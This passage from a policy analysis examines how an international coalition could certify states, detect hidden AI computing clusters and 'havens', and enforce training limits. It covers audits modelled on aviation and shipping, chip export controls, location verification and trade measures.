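Before a coalition can penalise havens, someone has to decide which states qualify as havens. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization for a similar job. It would certify states instead of companies, much as existing bodies review how governments supervise airlines, ships and banks.

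### How certification would work

The organization would write minimum standards with national regulators. Each government would put the standards into its own law and inspect its own companies. The organization would then check that each government had the necessary laws and could enforce them.

In one version of the standards, a developer needs a licence to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and a data centre needs one if it has more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres must account for every chip they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train the most advanced models.

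Trager and colleagues prefer to certify states because foreign inspectors inside a leading AI company could learn its training methods and take them home. If American officials inspect American companies, fewer secrets are at risk. A small state without its own experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf, but would have to punish any violations itself.

The organization could not punish a state directly, but other governments would restrict imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring members to impose these restrictions to keep their own certificates, so that a government could not spare an ally without risking its own access to markets. They admit that this might backfire if a major economy left, because others could then drop their restrictions too.

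A coalition enforcing a training limit could copy this procedure, but it would need stricter standards. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a state could host a forbidden training run at a military base and keep its certificate. The proposal also licenses large training runs that the draft treaty would ban.

### What reviewers would have to prove

A state without a certificate has only failed to show that its controls work. Calling it a haven is a more serious claim, because reviewers must show both that prohibited or unsupervised work takes place there and that the government knew about it or failed to check.

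Reviewers need separate evidence that somebody in a state is breaking the rules and that its government is neglecting enforcement. Even a competent government can miss a hidden computing cluster, so finding one doesn't prove neglect. An inspection office with no inspectors does show neglect, but there may be nothing in the country to find. Reviewers can examine a state's laws, its enforcement or the results, but none of these is enough by itself.

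Laws are the easiest to check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information and 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were to manage the risks of advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The assessment was not meant to rank countries or identify havens. A similar exercise could quickly show which governments have no law requiring owners to register large clusters, but it could not show whether owners obey such laws where they exist.

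### Aviation audits as a test of enforcement

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited governments' supervision of aviation since 1999. Its auditors ask standard questions about eight parts of the system, including legislation, staff training, licensing and inspections. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors record a failure when they cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so a government that inspects its airlines but keeps no records could fail.

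The global average score was about 68% at the end of 2024. States scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57%), followed by continuing inspections and qualified staff (both 63%). All three are part of a regulator's daily work, which a review of legislation would largely miss.

An AI audit could work in much the same way. Reviewers could choose entries from the state's register of clusters, visit them and count the chips. They could ask what the regulator did the last time a data centre failed to file a report. They could also try to rent 1,000 chips without giving a real name, a test similar to the one researchers ran on company-formation firms.

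A poor audit does not prove that anything dangerous is happening. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that a "significant safety concern", its most serious type of finding, does not necessarily mean that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns were unresolved across Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

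Governments can also delay an audit. Between 2022 and 2024, states asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's separate audits of aviation security, often so late that ICAO could not arrange another audit in time. Twice a year, ICAO publishes a bulletin naming the states that ask to delay its safety audits. Delay would be a much bigger problem for an AI review, because a developer could finish a forbidden run in a few weeks and move the chips before the inspectors arrived. An AI certificate could expire automatically if the government postponed the audit.

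By the end of 2006, only 87 of ICAO's 189 member states had agreed to publish excerpts from their audits (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). All had agreed to publish results by mid-2008, but each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). An AI coalition should probably decide before the first audit what it will publish, because no government will have a bad result to hide yet.

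The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It puts a country in Category 2 if the government does not supervise airlines to ICAO's standards. Missing laws are one possible reason, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. After an assessment in October 2018, Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996. Its airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows that Costa Rica had returned to Category 1 by April 2025, while Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2.

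That penalty suits an airline industry that wants to grow, but it would be too weak against an AI haven that already had all the chips it needed.

### Ship detentions as a test of results

Port inspectors can judge a ship registry by the condition of its ships. They can detain a ship with serious defects until its owner repairs them. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mostly European maritime authorities shares these inspection results and uses them to rank registries.

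For many years the group sorted registries into white, grey and black lists with a statistical formula. It treated a detention rate of 7% as normal and counted inspections over three years. A registry with *n* inspections went on the blacklist if its detentions exceeded:

0.07*n* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*)

The last term allows for bad luck. With 100 inspections, the limit was 11.7, so a registry needed at least 12 detentions, or 12%, to be blacklisted. With 1,000 inspections, it needed only 84, or 8.4%, because chance is less likely to explain a high rate in a large sample. The white list used the same allowance in the other direction, so a registry with 100 inspections could have no more than two detentions, and one with 30 could not qualify even with none. That registry stayed on the grey list, so a grey listing could simply mean that there was too little evidence.

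An AI review could handle uncertainty the same way, but it would have much less data, because ships come to the inspectors, while AI inspectors would have to enter the host state. Suppose they visited 100 randomly chosen chip buyers in a country and found no undeclared cluster. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 3% of buyers could still have one. In a country with 2,000 buyers, that would be up to 60 clusters.

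Counting violations could also penalize governments for reporting honestly, because one that searched hard and reported ten hidden clusters would look worse than one that never searched. The review should count only the clusters that foreign inspectors find, and give the host credit for those it finds and closes itself.

### Evidence of undeclared chips

**Sales records.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because very few companies can make the chips and a developer might be able to spread one training run over several sites. But records of past sales are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to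 the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Sales records often show who bought the chips but not where they are installed. A review that relies on these records could miss a haven where a foreign company owns the chips, and could wrongly flag a trading hub that resells them. Smuggled chips may be recorded under the wrong country. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

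Electricity records can help reviewers find large AI sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern, so reviewers may mistake them for AI sites. Reviewers also need the local power company to share honest records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. A cluster of 100 H100s is harder to find this way because it draws only about 100 kilowatts, similar to millions of ordinary businesses.

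**Satellite images.** Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre's cooling equipment is its most visible feature. A 10,000-chip site could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or chillers that normally serve much larger buildings. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A 100-chip cluster can fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. The test included only a few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even a perfect image would not show whether the chips were training a forbidden model.

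Developers could also hide a site underwater or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible, though probably harder than other ways to cheat. Outsiders would have the best chance of noticing it during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pretend to be mining.

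**Site visits.** Inspectors can recognise a large data centre as soon as they walk in, so the main difficulty is knowing where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns of hidden rooms inside declared data centres. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Its 24 hours' notice might be long enough to remove a small cluster, although officials are allowed to search vehicles leaving the site. If inspectors find an empty room, they still won't know whether it held chips before they arrived.

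**Informants.** Engineers, electricians and chip dealers may know about a site that no satellite can find. The draft treaty protects them from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum. These benefits could also encourage false reports. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for war. He later admitted he had made it up. Reviewers should therefore look for separate evidence, such as sales records or unexplained power use, before acting on an informant's story.

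### The smallest site that matters

The smallest cluster reviewers need to find depends on how long it would take to complete a forbidden run. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^24 operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 16 chips would need five years.

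The assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 8-bit precision and 50% use, give shorter times.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% use | Time at 8-bit precision and 50% use | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Very large building and power supply |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Unusual cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Similar to a hospital or supermarket |
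| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Can fit in a shipping container |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Almost none |

A review body should plan for the faster times, because a developer breaking the law has an incentive to use the quicker method. Even under the slower assumptions, a data centre just below Trager and colleagues' licensing threshold of 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

The longer the interval between inspections, the fewer chips are needed to finish a training run between them. If inspectors checked every site once a year, a cluster of 79 chips could finish a run between visits, or 32 chips on the faster assumptions. If they came every six years, as FATF's reviewers aim to, 13 chips would be enough even at the slower speed, fewer than the draft treaty's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters. Few developers would want to wait six years for a model that might be out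 of date when it was finished, but a government that cannot train the model any other way may accept a wait of one year.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree with Scher and colleagues that outsiders can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but warn that a deliberately hidden site of that size could escape notice. A year-long run that reaches the coalition's training limit needs only 79 chips, less than a hundredth of that number. The gap would widen if the coalition lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, the run would need 26 chips after one year and nine after two.

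A higher limit would make the search far easier. Of the four fixed-ceiling proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A year-long training run of that size needs about 79,000 chips and 79 megawatts of power, and satellites could probably find a facility that large. But that limit would also allow training runs 1,000 times larger than the draft treaty does, and some of the resulting models might be ones the coalition wanted to prevent.

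With a limit of 10^24, host governments do much of the searching, so an audit of how well they search matters more than the satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government should find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. On their assumptions, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run.

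However, this two-year timetable conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the draft treaty. A state that kept to the timetable could be in breach for more than a year and a half. The coalition would need to resolve this contradiction before accusing any state of neglect.

### When a state refuses entry

A review body that misses a haven could allow a forbidden training run, while one that accuses an innocent state could reduce that state's trade and make other governments distrust the review. It makes sense to question a state on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before imposing sanctions.

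Refusing an inspection is suspicious, but states can have legitimate reasons for it. Suppose that five of 100 states are havens and four of those five refuse to admit inspectors. Ten of the other 95 also refuse, because they want to protect military or commercial secrets. Only four of the 14 states that refuse are havens, so in this example a refusal raises the chance that a state is a haven from 5% to 29%. That justifies investigating the state further, but not declaring it a haven.

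Iraq shows how badly wrong governments can be when they infer from a state's obstruction that it is hiding something. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it was still hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

If states could refuse entry to reviewers without consequences, every haven would refuse. One solution is to require a state to show that its controls work before it can hold a certificate, and to require reviewers to prove that a state is a haven before they call it one. A government that refused entry would then lose its certificate, and with it the right to buy chips from members. The coalition would call the state a haven and consider sanctions only if independent pieces of evidence pointed to a particular site or to officials who were protecting one.

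Inspectors can also make it easier for a government to accept an inspection. Under the draft treaty, the inspected government must approve the members of the team, and the inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement. A government that refuses under those conditions has a weaker excuse. However, these rules bind only parties to the treaty. The draft's Executive Council can only ask a non-party for information, so denying a non-party a certificate would be fairer than accusing it of a breach.

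### Who should decide

The leading AI states may reject majority voting, but consensus would let any one of them protect a haven. Trager and colleagues discuss other ways to give powerful states more influence, such as weighted votes and permanent seats. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could do the same for the leading AI states.

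Reserved seats would give those states a reason to take part, but would not stop them from protecting their allies. To make that harder, the coalition could separate findings of fact from decisions on penalties. Inspectors would publish their findings, and the board could overturn a finding only by consensus. A haven's ally would then have to persuade every other member, including the one that had asked for the inspection. FATF has a similar rule for changes to its experts' reports, but not for its decisions on listing.

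Aviation comes close to this arrangement. ICAO publishes its concerns about a state, and the United States, the European Union and China each decide what to do about that state's airlines. Russia's treatment suggests that this separation matters. ICAO named Russia among the states with unresolved safety concerns, while FATF's members have never agreed to put it on their current lists. But the two bodies were judging different things, and a finding about aircraft does less political damage than a financial blacklist. An AI finding would probably be closer to the blacklist, particularly if everyone knew that a ban on chip sales would follow.

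## Withholding chips, equipment and cloud services

A ban on chip sales is a serious threat because few governments could replace the chips they lost. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint because they can cut others off. How much a cutoff would hurt a haven depends on which stage the coalition closes and what the haven already owns.

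### From design to repair

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the memory and the processor in one unit.

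Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell build the finished units into servers. Too many companies make servers for this step to be a chokepoint, but none can build an AI server without the chips. Repair is even harder to control. In mid-2025 about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China.

The times in the table are rough estimates for a host that buys finished servers from abroad, as nearly every likely haven would.

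| What suppliers withhold | What the host loses | When it would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Computing that local firms rent abroad, and any local sites that foreign operators close | Within days |
| Chips and servers | Expansion and replacements | At the next delivery |
| Software updates and support | Fixes for faults and security holes | Within months |
| Spare parts and repair | Some of its chips each year, as they fail | Over several years |
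| Chip fabrication, memory and packaging | Chips of its own design | After several months, when orders in production run out |
| Lithography machines | Nothing, unless it has chip factories | After years |

Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Withholding lithography machines would limit which other countries could make chips for havens, but only slowly, since factories can keep using the machines they have. It would do nothing to a haven that already has many Nvidia servers.

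The United States can cut a haven off at several of these stages without asking the countries where the work takes place. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever the buyer is. TSMC therefore can't freely ship an Nvidia chip from Taiwan to a country that Washington has cut off. Under American rules, chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the government narrowed the ways to show this for chips from designers it has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A haven would therefore struggle to get around a ban by ordering chips of its own design.

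### Making supply depend on conduct

Cloud companies could act fastest. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies renting out large amounts of compute should verify customers' identities, keep records of their use and refuse service to those who break the rules. The companies already collect much of the information they would need. Billing and basic technical data show how much compute a customer has used, and probably whether the customer was training a model or running one. Checking finer details, such as what data the model was trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

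The scheme would fail if customers could move to a country with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt it. States could encourage this by forming a club whose providers serve customers in any member state freely but refuse large jobs from customers in states without the same checks. This would put pressure on a host whose companies rent compute abroad, but would not affect a cluster that a tenant in the host state owns outright.

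Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The certificates would be much like those that Trager and colleagues propose. The agreement would begin by giving every chip a unique number and listing the chips in a register. Random audits would come next, followed by security features in the chips. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

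The draft treaty bars parties from selling AI chips to any non-party, and Scher and colleagues would extend export controls to the inputs for making chips. Customs officers could apply the ban on sales more easily than Belfield's condition, because they would need only a list of parties. But under the ban, a non-party that registered its clusters and admitted inspectors would get no more chips than one that refused. Belfield's condition gives non-parties a reason to cooperate even if they never sign, so it looks better suited to hosts that are careless rather than hostile.

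### The American tiers and the Gulf bargains

The United States has tried several versions of conditional supply, though its main aim was to keep computing power from China. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and blocked almost all sales to countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, and a government could double its quota by signing a technology security agreement with the United States.

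That offer was close to the one an AI coalition would want to make, but nobody found out whether it worked. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule would have done little to prevent small forbidden runs. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 chips without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the national quota. That many chips could complete a forbidden run in about a week.

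The Trump administration replaced quotas with individual deals. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had both been in the capped tier, but the 2025 plans for the Emirates allowed 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the old rule had allowed over almost three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

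These bargains are the best evidence that governments and companies will change their conduct to get chips. They are weaker evidence that states would accept training limits, because their conditions concerned security and ties with China, and the Gulf states gave up little that they wanted to keep. A treaty would require them to turn away paying tenants. The bargains also gave them a large stock of chips. Even if each GB300 counted as only one H100, 35,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, so the United States would have much less control over a buyer after delivery than before.

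### The rules in force in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the tier rule and introduced new controls, under which sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that a qualifying American company in Malaysia can import without one.

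BIS did this without the usual public consultation, and the rule took effect three days after the agency filed it. A FATF listing takes more than two years. An AI coalition might need to act as quickly as BIS did if a haven were about to receive a large shipment. However, the five governments had no review in which to contest the finding before the rule took effect.

The other new control (BIS, 2026) covers remote access through data centres in third countries, the arrangement that Alibaba and ByteDance used in Southeast Asia. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The control still applies after the sale, including when an operator later resells the chips or takes on such a customer. Data centres that already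 provide that much compute to these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. A customer renting just under that amount could reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days at 16-bit precision and 40% use, or in about 15 days at 8-bit precision and 50% use. The control could seriously slow a company that wants to train one of the largest models, but the draft treaty would need a much lower limit.

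The American rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A Chinese company needs permission to rent 1,000 chips for harmless work, while an Emirati company can rent 10,000 for a run that the draft treaty would ban. An AI coalition would have to change this test as well as the threshold, because it would want sellers to ask every customer about the size of the job.

The US State Department began Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate suppliers. Its members promise to cooperate on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The European Union signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and the next day IANS's *AI security* (2026) put the membership at 24. On 15 November ten governments, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, signed a further declaration in San Francisco.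 It proposes five working groups, including one on technology security, but leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records to pick out suspicious shipments. The system would start in Panama and could be directly useful against havens. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

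Pax Silica includes many of the countries that could cut off a haven, but its purpose conflicts with the draft treaty's. By August the State Department had prepared a letter telling 35 governments to choose between its coalition and a rival Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The draft treaty would need the United States and China to withhold chips together. If they remain rivals, a state cut off by one could offer to side with the other in return for supplies.

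### A host with 10,000 chips

Suppose a host state has 10,000 H100s when the coalition stops all deliveries, spare parts and repairs. The effect depends on how fast the chips fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the faults that occurred over 54 days while Meta trained a large language model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

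That rate probably overstates permanent losses, since a restart or a repair can fix some faults. But a host without spare parts might also lose working chips when other parts of a server fail, and older chips may fail more often. The table therefore includes a much worse case, in which half the remaining chips fail every year. The run times assume 16-bit precision and 40% use.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips left at 9% a year | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chips left at 50% a year | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
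|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2.9 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 9,100 | 3.2 | 5,000 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 8,280 | 3.5 | 2,500 | 12 |
| 3 | 7,540 | 3.8 | 1,250 | 23 |

After three years at Meta's rate, the host would still have about 7,500 chips and could complete a forbidden run in under four days. It could have completed about 330 such runs by then. Even in the worse case, a run would take little more than three weeks. If the coalition had cut its limit by two-thirds each year to keep up with better algorithms, the 7,500 chips would reach the new limit in about three and a half hours.

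The cut-off would do much more to keep the host from training the largest models. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The full stock could match that in 58 days at the start and in 77 days after three years. But Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, which would take 10,000 H100s almost 1,600 years. Withholding chips is therefore a strong way to enforce a limit near the size of the largest runs, but a very weak way to enforce one at 10^24 FLOP once a host has its stock.

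A commercial host would still lose income. At the November rental price used earlier, 10,000 H100s rented 70% of the time bring in about $240 million a year. If prices held, the 7,500 remaining after three years would bring in about $180 million. Most operators would expect to replace their chips by then, and customers would leave for providers with newer ones. The largest loss would come after several years, which might be too late to influence a government facing an election next spring.

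A coalition would therefore gain most by setting conditions before the first large delivery. It could also send chips in small batches and inspect each batch in use before releasing the next. If the host broke its promises after receiving 1,000 of 10,000 chips, it would have enough to complete a forbidden run in a month, but it would not receive the other 9,000.

### Chinese chips, resale and lost sales

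China is the most likely alternative supplier. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, although software written for Nvidia chips needs work to run well on it. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. That shortage would hardly affect a small haven, although it matters for the largest models. About 2,000 of these chips, or 1% of a year's output at that level, would match the 1,600 H100s that can complete a forbidden run in a week. Replacing the whole stock in the example would take about 6% of that output.

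China could easily supply a haven, so whether it joins the treaty matters more to a coalition than how good its chips are. If China joined and complied, havens would largely lose their second source of chips. If it stayed outside, the threat to withhold American chips would mostly affect hosts that wanted the best hardware or had other reasons to stay close to the United States. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely the bottlenecks in the supply chain are to ease.

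A haven could also buy American chips through another country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that tracing such sales means following goods through many companies and countries, and that BIS has very few people for the job. CyberScoop cites reports that a Chinese businesswoman helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A haven would need far fewer chips. At double the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 1,600 smuggled H100s would cost about $100 million. That price would deter many buyers, but not a government that wanted the model for military use.

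Suppliers would lose little by refusing one small haven. The 10,000 chips in the example cost about $313 million, and while AI chips are scarce the seller can find another buyer. Refusing a large market costs much more. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This change and the abandoned tiers give large buyers some reason to expect American controls to loosen if they wait. A coalition could make its threat more credible by writing the conditions into the treaty, so that one government could not waive them for its own exporters.

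### Location checks and remote disabling

Suppliers would have more control after a sale if they could tell where a chip was. The most developed method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

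Suppose a company in Malaysia says its chips are near Singapore, but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a server near Singapore would need at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, and about 26 through ordinary optical fibre. A reply in 3 milliseconds would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device closer to the server.

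Researchers have demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), but no American law yet requires them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but he has nothing from them in writing. Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool that could indicate which country their chips are in, but the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

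In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of location checks. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit.

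Location checks would help against resale, but they would not detect a host that kept its chips where it had promised and used them for forbidden work. To stop such work, a supplier would need a way to switch the chips off. One design gives each chip a licence that must be renewed periodically with a new code signed by the manufacturer. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. An operator could not avoid this by disconnecting the chip from the internet, because the licence would still expire.

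Much would depend on the length of the licence. With a 90-day licence, the host in the example could complete about 31 forbidden runs between losing its supplier and losing its chips. To keep 10,000 chips from reaching 10^24 FLOP on one licence, the manufacturer would have to limit each chip to 10^20 operations, or about three days of work. Every lawful customer would then need a new code twice a week, and a fault or cyberattack at the manufacturer could stop systems in hospitals and banks as well as in the haven.

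Remote disabling is further from use than location checks. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft bill contained no mandatory kill switch and put off stronger controls, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Buyers would have good reason to object to a foreign government holding such a switch, and some would probably choose Chinese chips instead. Joint control by several treaty members might reassure them, but each additional government with a veto would make it harder to disable a haven's chips in time. These features would mostly come with new hardware, so the chips that hosts already own would keep running.

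## Closing markets without breaking trade law

A host that has already stockpiled chips may still depend on selling goods and services abroad, and a coalition could restrict those sales. If the host belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as most of the likely hosts do, it could complain that the restrictions break its rules. Iran and North Korea are not members, so they could not make such a complaint.

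### What each penalty would cost the host

Trager and colleagues propose banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. A coalition could also put extra duties on everything a host exports, stop its own companies from trading cloud and data services with the host, or exclude the host's companies from government contracts.

The cost to the host would vary widely with the range of goods covered. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier leaves about $224 million a year in the country. Suppose the host also sells the coalition $3 billion of goods a year, including $50 million of goods that contain AI trained in the host country. A ban on the AI goods could reduce sales by at most $50 million. If a general duty forced all exporters to cut their prices by 10% to keep their customers, they would lose $300 million, more than the data centre brings in. But much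 of that loss would fall on farmers and factory workers who have nothing to do with AI.

A ban on buying computing from the host would affect the data centre itself. In the earlier example, the centre earns $1,910 million a year in rent and has costs of $810 million. If customers who paid 40% of the rent left, profit would fall from $1,100 million to $336 million, and the tax on it from $165 million to about $50 million. Losing 58% of the rent would leave no profit to tax. A developer training a forbidden model on its own chips would hardly be affected, because it has no customers.

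Exclusion from government contracts is the easiest penalty to defend legally. The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the members that have joined it, fewer than a third of the total, so most hosts have no general right to bid for foreign contracts. But small hosts sell little to foreign governments, so the threat would matter more to a large data-centre operator that wanted public contracts in coalition countries.

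### What a customs officer could check

A customs officer can inspect a robot but cannot see where the model that controls it was trained. The model's file may contain no trustworthy record of the data centre that produced it. AI can also help make a product without becoming part of it. For example, a drug molecule designed with a forbidden model is identical to the same molecule discovered by a chemist without AI. Online services do not pass through a port, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

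The officer would therefore have to rely on documents. An importer could declare which models a product contains and where their developers trained them, and would be fined if the declaration were false. A regulator in a certified state could confirm the training record. This might work for a robot maker that buys its model from one company, but a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers may not know what software each of them uses.

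The coalition would also have to decide what it means for a product to "embody" AI. If the rule covered any use of AI in production, a customs officer might have to turn away shirts because the factory used a haven's model to plan its shifts. Only a rule limited to products that contain the model looks enforceable.

Another option is to presume that all goods from a haven break the rule. Since June 2022, American law has treated goods from China's Xinjiang region as products of forced labour unless the importer can show otherwise. A similar presumption would spare customs officers from investigating software. It would also come close to banning all the haven's exports, because few companies could prove that no forbidden AI had helped to make their products. It would still miss a robot made elsewhere that runs a model copied from the haven.

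### Equal treatment and the ban on import restrictions

If coalition members banned AI-controlled robots from an uncertified host but still imported similar robots from certified states, the host could complain to the WTO. The panel hearing the case would begin with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods.

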